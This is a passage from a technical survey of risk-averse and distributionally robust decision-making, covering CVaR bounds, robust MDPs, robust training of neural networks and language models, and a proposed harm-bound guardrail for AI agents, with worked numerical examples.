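K = KL(π‖π₀) + ln(N/δ)
ε = √( ln(N/δ)/(2αn) ) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn)

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

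average over π of the predictors' true CVaRs ≤ Ĉ + √( 5.4 · Ĉ · K/(αn) ) + 2εĈ + 5.4 · K/(αn)

The proof first writes the CVaR of a fixed predictor's loss as a mean, by multiplying each loss by the worst-case density from the CVaR dual. In a sample these weights average close to 1, which keeps the weighted sample mean below (1 + ε) times the sample CVaR. The proof then applies the inequality behind the KL dual to a scaled estimation error. The average of this error over π is at most KL(π‖π₀) plus a term that doesn't depend on π and can be controlled because π₀ doesn't depend on the data. A poor prior therefore leaves the bound valid but makes KL(π‖π₀) large. For example, the divergence is about 10 when π is π₀ restricted to a set of predictors with prior probability 1 in 22,000.

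The sample size enters mainly through αn, the expected number of observations in the tail. For a KL divergence of 10 and a total failure probability of 5%, the bounds are:

| Observations | α = 0.05, Ĉ = 0.2 | α = 0.05, Ĉ = 0 | α = 0.01, Ĉ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.18 | Above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

A value above 1 is useless because no loss exceeds 1. When Ĉ is zero, the margin shrinks like 1/(αn) instead of 1/√(αn). Mhammedi and colleagues stress this advantage over the bound that an older proof technique would give.

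The result covers the average CVaR of predictors drawn from π, so a single draw could be worse. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that also apply to a single drawn predictor. These bounds replace the KL divergence with the log density ratio of π to π₀ at that predictor.

The theory also extends to ambiguity sets that limit both the density and a divergence such as KL, and to reweightings of known subgroups. For the ten losses, combining the CVaR density limit of 5 with a KL radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case expected loss of 4.02, the same as the KL ball alone. With a KL radius of ln 5, the combination gives 8.5, which equals the CVaR and is lower than the KL ball's 9.20.

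All these bounds assume that future outcomes come from the same distribution as the data. They certify how well predictors perform but don't give the probability that a model is true.

### Approximate posteriors

Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for most large models, so practitioners use approximations, which are often least accurate in the tail. Variational methods choose the q in a simple family that minimises KL(q‖posterior). This objective penalises q heavily for putting mass where the posterior has little, but hardly at all for leaving out a small part of the posterior.

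In the three-model example, suppose an approximation drops the third model, which has a posterior mass of 0.1, and rescales the other two. The divergence is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, but the posterior CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 10 to 3. In general, an approximation can drop the worst 1% of a posterior with a divergence of only 0.01.

Ignoring correlations between parameters can also make the CVaR margin too small or too large, depending on the decision. Suppose two parameters have a normal posterior with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best normal approximation without correlation gives each a standard deviation of 0.31. If a decision's expected loss is the sum of the parameters, the CVaR margin at α = 0.05 drops from 4.1 to 0.9. If it is their difference, the margin rises from 0.65 to 0.91.

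Ensembles have too few members to represent a small tail. A typical ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting points, with each result given equal weight. Even if five members were independent draws from the exact posterior, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of them fell in its worst 5%. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one in the worst 1%, and many more for the far smaller α that the posterior-mass bound requires. In practice the members also share their training data and architecture, so they can all make the same mistake.

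A KL ball around an approximate posterior can't restore models the approximation misses, because it contains only reweightings of the models already included. An approximate posterior can serve as π in a PAC-Bayes bound, but for an ensemble, KL(π‖π₀) is infinite if the prior π₀ is continuous, because π puts all its mass on a few exact parameter settings. Adding noise to each member's parameters makes the divergence finite, but the bound then applies to the noisy predictors.

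## How do the bounds extend to sequential decisions?

So far, the decision-maker has acted once and faced a single outcome. A robot or factory controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation for the next one.

The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, incurs a loss ℓ(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), however it reached s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The lowest expected total loss from s onwards, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

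V(s) = min over a of { ℓ(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′) }

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later losses less weight. Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from the last step. If there is no last step and γ is below 1, it applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V converges.

### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

In practice, the transition probabilities are estimates. A robust MDP gives each state and action an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities and uses the worst of them:

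V(s) = min over a of { ℓ(s, a) + γ · max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) }

The inner maximum is an ordinary worst-case mean with V as the loss, so the earlier duals for KL and Wasserstein sets still apply. If every true transition distribution lies in its set, V is an upper bound on the policy's true expected total loss.

This equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each state and action independently. Rectangularity makes the problem solvable one state at a time, but it also allows the worst cases for all states and actions to occur together.

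A van drives two legs, each with an estimated 10% chance of a delay that causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 2. The planner fears that a delay could be up to ten times as likely as estimated. A rectangular set allows both estimates to be wrong at once, so in the worst case both delays are certain and the mean loss is 20. If the planner knows that at most one estimate is wrong, the worst case is a certain delay on one leg and a 10% chance of delay on the other, for a mean loss of 11. A detour with a certain loss of 15 therefore looks better than the original route under the rectangular set, but worse if at most one estimate can be wrong.

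Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that robust MDPs are NP-hard in general when the uncertainty sets are not rectangular, meaning that they link the errors in different states. Mannor and colleagues had earlier found a tractable case in which only a limited number of errors can occur along a path.

Chow and colleagues also cite Osogami's result that reapplying a coherent risk measure at every step is equivalent to using a rectangular robust MDP. For the van, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 on each leg, so the step-by-step total is 20. The CVaR of the total loss is only 11, because the worst 10% of trips are made up of the 1% with two delays and another 9% with one.

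### CVaR of the total loss

The two values of 11 agree for a reason. Chow and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the total loss is the worst expected loss when an adversary can multiply transition probabilities along the way, provided that the product of the multipliers on any path is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1 the adversary has a budget of 10. It can use all of it to make the delay on the first leg certain, but then it has to leave the second leg alone. (The multipliers may need to depend on the losses so far. The paper writes them as functions of the current state, which is enough only if the state records that history.)

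Applying CVaR duality to whole paths can protect against both bad luck and model errors, and is less conservative than assuming rectangularity. However, CVaR of the total loss is time-inconsistent, so the best policy at the start may no longer look best midway.

An example from Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this once their rewards are subtracted from 100 to give losses. Chance sends the agent to state A or state B with equal probability. In B the loss is 90. In A the agent can accept a loss of 100, or gamble on losing 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. At α = 0.7 the CVaRs are:

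| Choice in A | CVaR at the start | CVaR after reaching A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 100 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Gamble | 107.1 | 85.7 |

At the start, the worst 70% of outcomes under the gamble consists of all the losses of 150 and 90, so the chance of losing nothing doesn't affect the CVaR. Once the agent is in A, a loss of 90 is no longer possible, and some of the zero losses enter the worst 70%. An agent that recalculates at that point will gamble, which raises the CVaR, as measured at the start, from 97.1 to 107.1. A bound on the CVaR of the total loss therefore holds only if the agent keeps to the original policy.

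One way to find that policy is to use the threshold formula for CVaR. For a fixed threshold t, ordinary dynamic programming can minimise the expected excess of the total loss over t if the state includes the loss so far. A second search then finds the best t, which is 90 in the example. In A, accepting gives an excess of 10 and gambling gives an expected excess of 0.4 × 60 = 24, so the agent accepts. The method is correct, but many researchers have considered it inefficient because the running loss is continuous and has no natural limits.

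### An incorrect shortcut

Tracking a tail fraction instead of the running loss looks more convenient, because it always lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, a theorem by Pflug and Pichler splits CVaR across the next states:

CVaR_α(L) = max over q of { Σ q(s) · (CVaR of L in state s at tail fraction α(s)) }, where α(s) = α · q(s)/p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of reaching s, and the adversary replaces it with q(s), which is at most p(s)/α. The new tail fraction α(s) is the share of outcomes in s that are among the worst α of all outcomes.

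Chow and colleagues turned this into a dynamic program that picks the best action for every state and tail fraction. They interpolated between a finite number of tail fractions and presented the method as finding the optimal policy for every α at once. Many later papers adopted it, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles.

Hau and colleagues showed that the method can fail however finely it divides the tail fractions. In their example α is 0.5. Accepting 100 in A gives a CVaR of 100 and gambling gives 114, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100. The dynamic program returns 96 because it lets the agent choose an action after seeing the adversary's q, when the agent actually has to commit to a policy first. The agent gambles if q(A) is above 0.6 and accepts if it is below. The adversary's best choice is 0.6, where both actions have a CVaR of 100 in A, and the total is 0.6 × 100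 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. If the program breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, it returns a policy with a CVaR of 114.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the program's value for a policy, stated in losses, never exceeds that policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore understates the policy's risk, which an upper bound must not do. They trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the running tail fraction. The adversary's worst reweighting of whole paths may imply a tail fraction at which the policy would have acted differently, so the program excludes that reweighting.

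They also prove that a single policy of this kind can't always be optimal for every α. The example above has the same difficulty. The best choice in A is to accept at α = 0.4 and to gamble at α = 0.9, but the tail fraction in A is 0.8 in both cases. A table of actions indexed by state and tail fraction would therefore need two different entries in the same cell. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

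The failure doesn't affect Chow and colleagues' equivalence between CVaR and budgeted model errors, or the dynamic program that tracks the running loss. The decomposition also remains exact for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the tail fraction. For EVaR, Hau and colleagues found that a published decomposition is wrong even for a fixed policy and derived a correct one for policy evaluation.

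VaR is not coherent, but it does have a decomposition that works for choosing a policy. To keep the probability of a loss above some level within α, the agent divides α among the next states and then stays within each state's share. Dividing α and choosing the actions are both minimisations, so their order doesn't matter. With CVaR, an adversary's maximisation comes between these two steps, so the order can matter.

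### Posteriors over the environment

A posterior over transition probabilities gives each policy a distribution of expected total losses. For each policy, y is the lowest value such that the policy's expected total loss is at most y with posterior probability 1 − δ. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor developed for MDPs, picks the policy with the lowest y. This is Bayesian risk optimisation with VaR, applied to whole policies.

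Optimising the criterion directly is hard in general. A common substitute is a robust MDP whose ambiguity sets are credible regions, which contain the true transition probabilities with a chosen posterior probability. Petrik and Russel (2019) argued in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that such sets are larger than necessary. If the value function V is known, the set for a state and action only has to make the worst-case mean of V large enough, without having to contain most of the posterior.

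With ten possible next states and plenty of data, the worst-case mean over a 95% credible ellipsoid is 4.11 posterior standard deviations above the average. If the value function V is known, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations is enough, by the same argument that earlier allowed a smaller KL ball. But V depends on the ambiguity sets, so Petrik and Russel build sets that work for several candidate value functions, and enlarge the sets if the solution produces a value function they don't yet cover.

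Smaller sets don't remove the conservatism of rectangularity. Suppose a policy passes once through each of 100 states, and the posterior errors in their contributions to the expected loss are independent, with the same standard deviation σ. If δ = 0.05 is divided equally among the states to guarantee all 100 contributions at once, each needs a margin of 3.29σ. The robust MDP adds up these worst cases, for a total margin of 329σ. That is 20 times the 16.4σ the percentile criterion needs, because the errors largely cancel in the sum.

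Neither approach accounts for what the agent will learn while acting. A Bayes-adaptive MDP does so by adding the current posterior to the state. Suppose a van makes two trips on a road that is either always clear or, with probability 0.2, always blocked. Each trip costs 10 if the van takes the road and it is blocked, and 4 if the van takes a detour.

| Policy | Expected loss | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
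|---|---|---|---|
| Road both times | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Detour both times | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Road first, then detour if it was blocked | 2.8 | 5.6 | 14 |

At α = 0.5 the policy that learns is best, but a planner that considered only fixed sequences of actions could not choose it. At the more cautious level of α = 0.2 the detour is best, so the van takes it and gets no information about whether the road is clear.

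*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the CVaR of the total return in this setting. This CVaR covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it, like the CVaR under the posterior predictive in the three-model example. The paper treats the problem as a game against an adversary who changes the transitions, and searches for a policy by simulating possible futures in a tree. According to Hau and colleagues, it extends Chow and colleagues' decomposition to Bayesian MDPs without proof. The search may still find good policies, but the value it reports is not a guaranteed bound. It is safer to estimate the CVaR by fixing the policy, simulating it under fresh draws from the posterior and applying the earlier sampling bounds.

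### Posteriors over the objective

An agent may also be unsure which losses it should minimise. In imitation learning, it watches demonstrations and tries to infer the demonstrator's objective, but many objectives can explain the same behaviour. For example, if no demonstrator crosses a red tile, red tiles may be dangerous or merely out of the way.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, put a posterior over reward functions and balanced the average against the tail. In terms of losses, their method minimises

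λ · (posterior mean of the expected loss) + (1 − λ) · (posterior CVaR of the expected loss)

The parameter λ sets the weight on the mean, from λ = 1, which ignores the risk of a wrong objective, to λ = 0, which considers only the tail. Suppose the tile has a posterior probability of 0.1 of being harmful. A short path across it has a loss of 1 if the tile is harmless and 20 if it is harmful, while a longer path always has a loss of 4. The short path has a mean loss of 2.9 and a CVaR of 10.5 at α = 0.2, so the method takes it only if λ is above about 0.86.

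Time inconsistency doesn't arise because the agent learns nothing new about the objective while acting and the CVaR applies to expected losses. A policy's expected loss is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so with a finite sample of reward functions, the threshold formula turns the problem into a linear program. Brown and colleagues tested this on small problems and found policies between the purely average-case and purely cautious ones.

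However, averaging over outcomes can make a random policy look safer than it is. Suppose there are two short paths, each with its own tile. With probability 0.2, exactly one of the tiles is harmful, and it is equally likely to be either. Always taking the same path gives a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.1. Choosing a path at random gives an expected loss of 10.5 whichever tile is harmful, so the CVaR falls to 10.5, even though the probability of losing 20 on any single trip is still 0.1.

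### Planning with partial observations

A robot with noisy sensors can't observe its state directly, so it maintains a belief, a posterior over its possible states, and uses it to plan. This planning problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Evaluating a policy means simulating many future beliefs, which is slow when the sensor model is complicated.

Pariente and Indelman simulate a cheaper sensor model and correct for the difference. Let Y be the total loss under the cheap model and L the total loss under the original one. If their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than ε, with ε < α, and no loss exceeds b, then

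CVaR_α(L) ≤ (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · CVaR_{α−ε}(Y)

The upper bound moves probability ε from the smallest losses to the largest possible loss, b, as in Thomas and Learned-Miller's sampling bound. If Y has the distribution of the ten losses, with α = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and b = 10, the upper bound is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9 = 9.25. The matching lower bound is 7. A planner can discard an action whose lower bound is above another action's upper bound.

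Pariente and Indelman tested this in three simulated tasks by replacing a mixture of normal distributions in the sensor model with a single normal distribution. In each task, the bounds separated a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one. Computing them was 20.9 times faster than with the original model in a navigation task, 8.9 times faster in a game of laser tag and 7.6 times faster in a pushing task. For a policy taken from a trained neural network, it was about 5 times faster.

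The evidence for the bounds themselves is weaker, because ε adds up over the planning horizon and ranged from 0.20 to 0.53 across the three tasks. When ε exceeds α, the upper bound becomes the largest possible loss, which is the same for a safe path and a dangerous one. This happens for laser tag at α = 0.5, the level used in the main tests, and for all three tasks at α = 0.1. Part of this problem is avoidable, because the formula for ε adds up the full integrated difference between the two sensor models when half of that difference is enough. Using half would lower ε for laser tag to about 0.26.

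To keep the bounds informative when ε is too large, Pariente and Indelman replace the largest possible loss with the largest simulated one. Their stated guarantee for this version can't hold in general. Suppose the two models are identical and, as in the earlier example, a loss of 1,000 occurs with probability 1 in 10,000. About 90% of samples of 1,000 contain no such loss, so the upper bound is 0, while the true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 10. The largest simulated loss can still help to rank paths, but the bound can't be certified without a known maximum loss.

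### Predictive control and robot navigation

Predictive control plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again with new measurements. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (Urkmez and Heshmati-Alamdari, 2026) applies it to linear systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances. The method fits a predictor to one recorded run by least squares and treats the predictor's errors as a sample of future disturbances. The controller minimises the worst-case expected cost and keeps the worst-case CVaR within a safety limit, with both worst cases taken over a Wasserstein ball around the resulting predictions.

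Both have the simple form derived earlier for losses with a bounded slope K. The cost rises by Kr, and the constraint becomes

empirical CVaR_α + K · r/α ≤ limit

With K = 1, α = 0.05 and r = 0.01, if an output must stay below 2, the empirical CVaR of its largest planned value can be at most 1.8.

Urkmez and Heshmati-Alamdari prove that, with a certain radius, the cost bound and the constraint hold with a chosen probability. The radius allows for error in the fitted predictor, which matters more when the current situation is far from those in the recorded run, and for sampling error in the disturbances, whose dimension is the number of outputs times the number of steps planned. With one output and a ten-step plan, halving the sampling part takes about 1,000 times as much data. They acknowledge that the radius may be too conservative. In their simulations, they tune separate radii for the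 cost and the constraint and replace the hard output limits with penalties, so the proof does not cover the tuned controller.

In robot navigation, a barrier condition limits how quickly the clearance between a robot and an obstacle may shrink, and the limit tightens as they get closer. When the obstacle's motion is uncertain, a CVaR barrier requires the condition to hold on average over the worst α share of its possible motions. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to propose a control input, together with a value of α and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. An optimiser then adjusts the proposed input as little as possible to satisfy the barriers.

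They simulated a wheeled robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 trips for each method:

| Method | Trips completed without a collision |
|---|---|
| CVaR barrier with a fixed tail fraction | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without a barrier | 58.2% |
| Learned policy with a barrier that ignores uncertainty | 83.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% |

With 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR succeeded in 88.2% of trips and the fixed CVaR barrier in 40.4%. Much of the advantage comes from the network. Among 20 obstacles, a version without the safety layer that used the same kind of observations still succeeded in 80.4% of trips. Adding barriers with fixed tail fractions and margins raised this to 84.8%, and letting the network adjust the margins raised it to 92.0%. The full method, in which the network also adjusts the tail fractions, reached 97.0%.

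The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results because it multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step, and the robot takes ten steps a second. The experiments allowed a total tail fraction of 0.5 per step across the three nearest obstacles. If the obstacles share it equally, the bound guarantees safety with a probability of only about 11% after one second. Under the same assumptions, a 95% guarantee over ten seconds would require a total of about 0.0014 per step, less than 1/300 of the experimental value. Wang and colleagues also gave the robot the parameters of the obstacles' motion uncertainty and let it violate the barriers when no input could satisfy them.

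## How well do these methods work on deep networks and AI agents?

In the navigation experiment, a neural network proposed the robot's movements and a separate optimiser limited their risk. A more direct approach is to train the network itself on a robust objective. The duals still apply, because they hold for any fixed decision and a trained network is a decision with millions of parameters. However, this often produces much the same network as ordinary training.

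### When reweighting changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that minimising the worst-case error over a divergence ball can return the ordinary classifier when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With only two possible losses, the worst distribution can only put more weight on the errors, and the most it can raise the error rate depends only on how common the errors already are.

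For example, two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 8% have worst-case error rates of 13.2% and 17.8% over a KL ball with r = 0.05. Their CVaRs at α = 0.2 are 25% and 40%. At any radius, the classifier with fewer errors has the lower worst case until both reach 100%, regardless of which examples each gets wrong.

In practice, networks train on a smoother loss, usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With this loss, robust and ordinary training can give different results. But a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and then the mean loss, the CVaR and the worst case over any reweighting are all close to zero. If a network's losses on new examples are the ten used earlier, with a CVaR of 8.5 at α = 0.2, its CVaR on the training set can still be close to 0, and reweighting the training examples cannot reveal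 the difference.

### Group DRO

Hu and colleagues suggested a smaller ambiguity set, in which only the shares of certain groups can change. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The overall mean loss is linear in the groups' shares, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest mean loss. Their method, group DRO, therefore minimises that group's mean loss. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network on the weighted loss.

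One of their tests was to tell whether a person had blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating being male as a sign of dark hair.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual regularisation | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual regularisation | 94.7% | 41.1% |
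| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the usual regularisation, both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, so the group weights had no effect. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented this, as did stopping the training early. Neither remedy helped the worst group under ordinary training, so the improvement required both regularisation and group weights.

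Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups those labels define. CVaR protects every sufficiently large group without group labels, but it has a different weakness.

### Wrong labels

CVaR training concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, and these may simply have the wrong label. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and that a network gives probability c to the true class in every case. Its log loss is −ln c on a correctly labelled example and −ln(1 − c) on a wrongly labelled one. At α = 0.1 and c of at least 0.5, the worst tenth consists of all the wrongly labelled examples and an equal number of correctly labelled ones, so

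CVaR = ½ · [ −ln c − ln(1 − c) ]

The CVaR is lowest at c = 0.5, when the network gives both classes the same probability, while the average loss is lowest at c = 0.95. A network that has learned the task perfectly can therefore lower its CVaR by making useless predictions.

Correct labels do not remove the effect entirely. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, prove under mild conditions that when some but not all classes have losses above a CVaR threshold, the true class probabilities do not minimise the expected excess over that threshold. In their example, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the best prediction for the log loss is about 0.61 and 0.39. The probabilities from a CVaR-trained network are cautious by design, so they are not estimates of how often each class occurs.

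### Preference data for language models

Wrong labels also matter when developers train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, each training example is a pair of answers, one of which a person preferred. The loss is

−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The margin m measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does.

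Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, aim to protect against a change in whose preferences the model must satisfy. They take the worst case over KL and Wasserstein balls. As in the KL dual, the KL version weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/λ). At λ = 1, a pair with a margin of 3 has a relative weight of 1.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a weight of 21. The larger weight helps if the second pair reflects the tastes of an under-represented group, but hurts if someone clicked on the wrong answer.

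*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with the wrong clicks. Its method, Dr. DPO, uses weights proportional to e^(−loss/λ), so the same two pairs have weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Its objective is

−λ ln E[ e^(−loss/λ) ]

This is a best case over distributions, with a penalty on their KL divergence from the data. It never exceeds the average loss, so it cannot be an upper bound on risk. Both papers call their methods distributionally robust, but the methods have opposite effects on training. Choosing between them requires knowing why the model disagrees with a label, which cannot be determined from the loss alone.

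### Random changes to the input

Instead of reweighting examples, a robust method can change the inputs. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst small perturbation δ of each input, for example a barely visible change to an image. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a method called probabilistically robust learning, which aims for a balance between average and worst-case performance. It draws the perturbations at random and uses CVaR to focus on the most damaging ones:

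minimise over networks: average over examples of { CVaR_α over δ of the loss at input x + δ }

At α = 1 this is ordinary training with random noise. As α approaches zero, it approaches adversarial training.

The two ends can be very far apart when the input has many dimensions. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives them all weights of the same size, whose squares add up to 1, and each number can change by at most ε. An adversary can then shift the classifier's score by √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. Independent, uniformly distributed changes mostly cancel, and the shift they cause has a standard deviation of only 0.58ε. The CVaR of this random shift is 1.5ε at α = 0.01 and only 2.9ε at α equal to one in a million.

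Protection against random changes therefore requires a smaller safety margin than protection against adversarial ones, about 1/36 as large at α = 0.01. The smaller margin is suitable for sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses. But an attacker can search for a harmful direction that random sampling would almost never find, so a low CVaR over random perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

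### Predictions from a set of distributions

Löhr and colleagues point out that computing the cautious probabilities that CVaR produces requires the true class probabilities. A network estimates these least reliably for rare classes, which often determine the tail. Their method, CreWare, replaces the single estimate with a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions for the label of a given input.

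CreWare starts from an ordinary trained network and compares the new input with the training examples, using the features that the network has learned. Each of the 200 nearest examples counts as evidence for its own class, with a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. Let e be the total weight and p̂ the resulting estimate of the class probabilities. The credal set starts from every p for which

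KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/c)/e

The user chooses the plausibility level c, a number between 0 and 1, and lower values give larger sets. The method then relaxes the KL ball to a lower and an upper limit for each class. Because the ball is reversed, the set can give positive probability to a class that is missing from the nearby data. That class's highest plausible probability is 1 − c^(1/e), where e is the total weight of the nearby data. At c = 0.95, this is 0.5% when e is 10, 5% when e is 1, and 40% when e is 0.1. The set is therefore wide mainly for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

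The final prediction minimises the worst expected excess over a threshold t:

minimise over predictions p: the largest E_q[ max(ℓ(p, Y) − t, 0) ] over all q in the credal set

Löhr and colleagues use a single t for all inputs and choose it by minimising the CVaR on held-out data. At c = 1, the set contains only the local estimate, so the rule minimises ordinary CVaR. At α = 1, the threshold has no effect, and the rule minimises the worst-case mean.

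The first test of CreWare measured whether its credal sets become wider for unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that an unfamiliar image is rated more uncertain than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, CreWare scored 0.931 against the similar images of CIFAR-100 and 0.980 against photographs of house numbers. The best of six other credal methods scored 0.918 and 0.972. The difference was much larger when a network trained on blood cells was tested on images of retinas. CreWare scored 0.995, while the others scored between 0.06 and 0.34 because they usually assigned less uncertainty to retinas than to blood cells. CreWare also needs only one network, whereas most of the other methods train ten.

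The next test measured the CVaR of the log loss on increasingly corrupted images of tissue, at tail fractions of 1%, 5% and 20%. CreWare did at least as well as two methods that train networks on CVaR directly: SQwash, which averages only the worst losses in each training batch, and AdaCVaR, which learns to sample difficult examples more often. CreWare's advantage grew with the severity of the corruption. Its mean loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

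Part of this advantage comes from the choice of loss. The log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the tail, and even a prediction that gives every class the same probability achieves a good CVaR. The differences between the methods were smaller with the Brier loss, which never exceeds 2.

### Missing evidence in triage and driving

A simulated triage problem shows more clearly what the credal set adds, because its losses depend on the decision made. A patient is healthy, has flu or has sepsis, and the options are to send the patient home, treat for flu or admit to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, but the training data contain only about 6 such cases instead of the usual 120.

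| Policy | CVaR of the cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost under the fitted network | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| CreWare | 6.7 | 1.97 |
| Intensive care for everyone | 8.0 | 5.8 |

The mean cost of the last policy can be calculated from the patients' frequencies and the cost table. Applying the same decision rule to the fitted network's own probabilities, or to an ensemble, also reduced the tail cost, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and raised the mean cost to about three times that of the fitted network.

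At α = 0.1, CreWare's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 regardless of how many of the 120 unusual cases were in the training data. SQwash avoided the worst decisions when the data included at least a few unusual cases, but failed when it included none, because training on the worst losses cannot help with patients who are absent from the data. With 30 unusual cases, CreWare no longer had an advantage over the ensemble; its CVaR was 6.49, compared with 6.36 for the ensemble.

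The simulation suits the method because its unusual septic patients lie far from most of the training data, so they have few close neighbours and the credal set widens. If a rare illness looked exactly like a common harmless one, its patients would have many healthy neighbours and the credal set would be narrow.

The driving task distinguishes bad luck from missing evidence. A direct road crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so 27% of trips on it crash. Its average reward is still 20.4, while a long detour always earns 14. The agent plans from records that contain k observations of each hazard cell and 1,000 of every other cell.

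An agent that maximised the estimated average reward crashed on 27% of trips. An agent that minimised CVaR at α = 0.1, but treated the estimated crash rates as exact, took the road when its records contained no crash. The agent with credal sets never crashed for any k between 1 and 50. It used c = 0.15, so after a single crash-free observation of a cell, its credal set allowed a crash probability of up to 0.85. After 50 crash-free observations, it still allowed up to 0.037 per cell, or 10.8% over the three cells. In the worst case, the worst tenth of trips therefore still consisted entirely of crashes.

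This caution also applies to safe cells. The credal sets are separate for each cell, so the worst cases can all occur together, as in a rectangular robust MDP. After 1,000 crash-free observations of each cell, the detour's 25 intermediate cells still have a combined worst-case crash probability of 4.6%. With only 100 observations of each, it would be 38%, and the agent could no longer be confident that the detour was safer.

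Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their credal sets allow formal guarantees. Any guarantee would probably vary greatly between experiments, because they use very different levels c. If the evidence were ordinary independent counts, then in large samples c = 0.15 in the driving task would correspond to a 95% confidence interval for a single probability, and c = 0.95 in the triage problem to an interval of only about 25%. The threshold t also comes from data without the corruption used in the image tests, so the CVaR on those data is not an upper bound on the CVaR after a shift.

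### Rejecting actions by a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues sought a formal guarantee in a 2024 proposal. An agent suggests an action, and a separate guardrail rejects it if an upper bound on its probability of harm exceeds a limit C. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory about the world assigns it a probability for each action. The guarantee requires the true theory to have positive prior probability.

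When the observations are independent, the guardrail looks for the theory with the largest value of

posterior mass × probability of harm

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior mass, so another theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. From then on, the bound is never below the true probability of harm, but since the sample size needed is unknown, it is hard to use as a certificate at any particular moment.

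If losing 20 counts as harm in the three-model example, the products are 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The third is the largest, so the bound is that model's harm probability, 50%. The average harm probability over the posterior is 11.5%.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are usually not independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the supermartingale argument, and their bound is the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. They also give a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With three equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the simpler bound in the example is 0.05/(0.05/3) = 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

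### The exploding bandit

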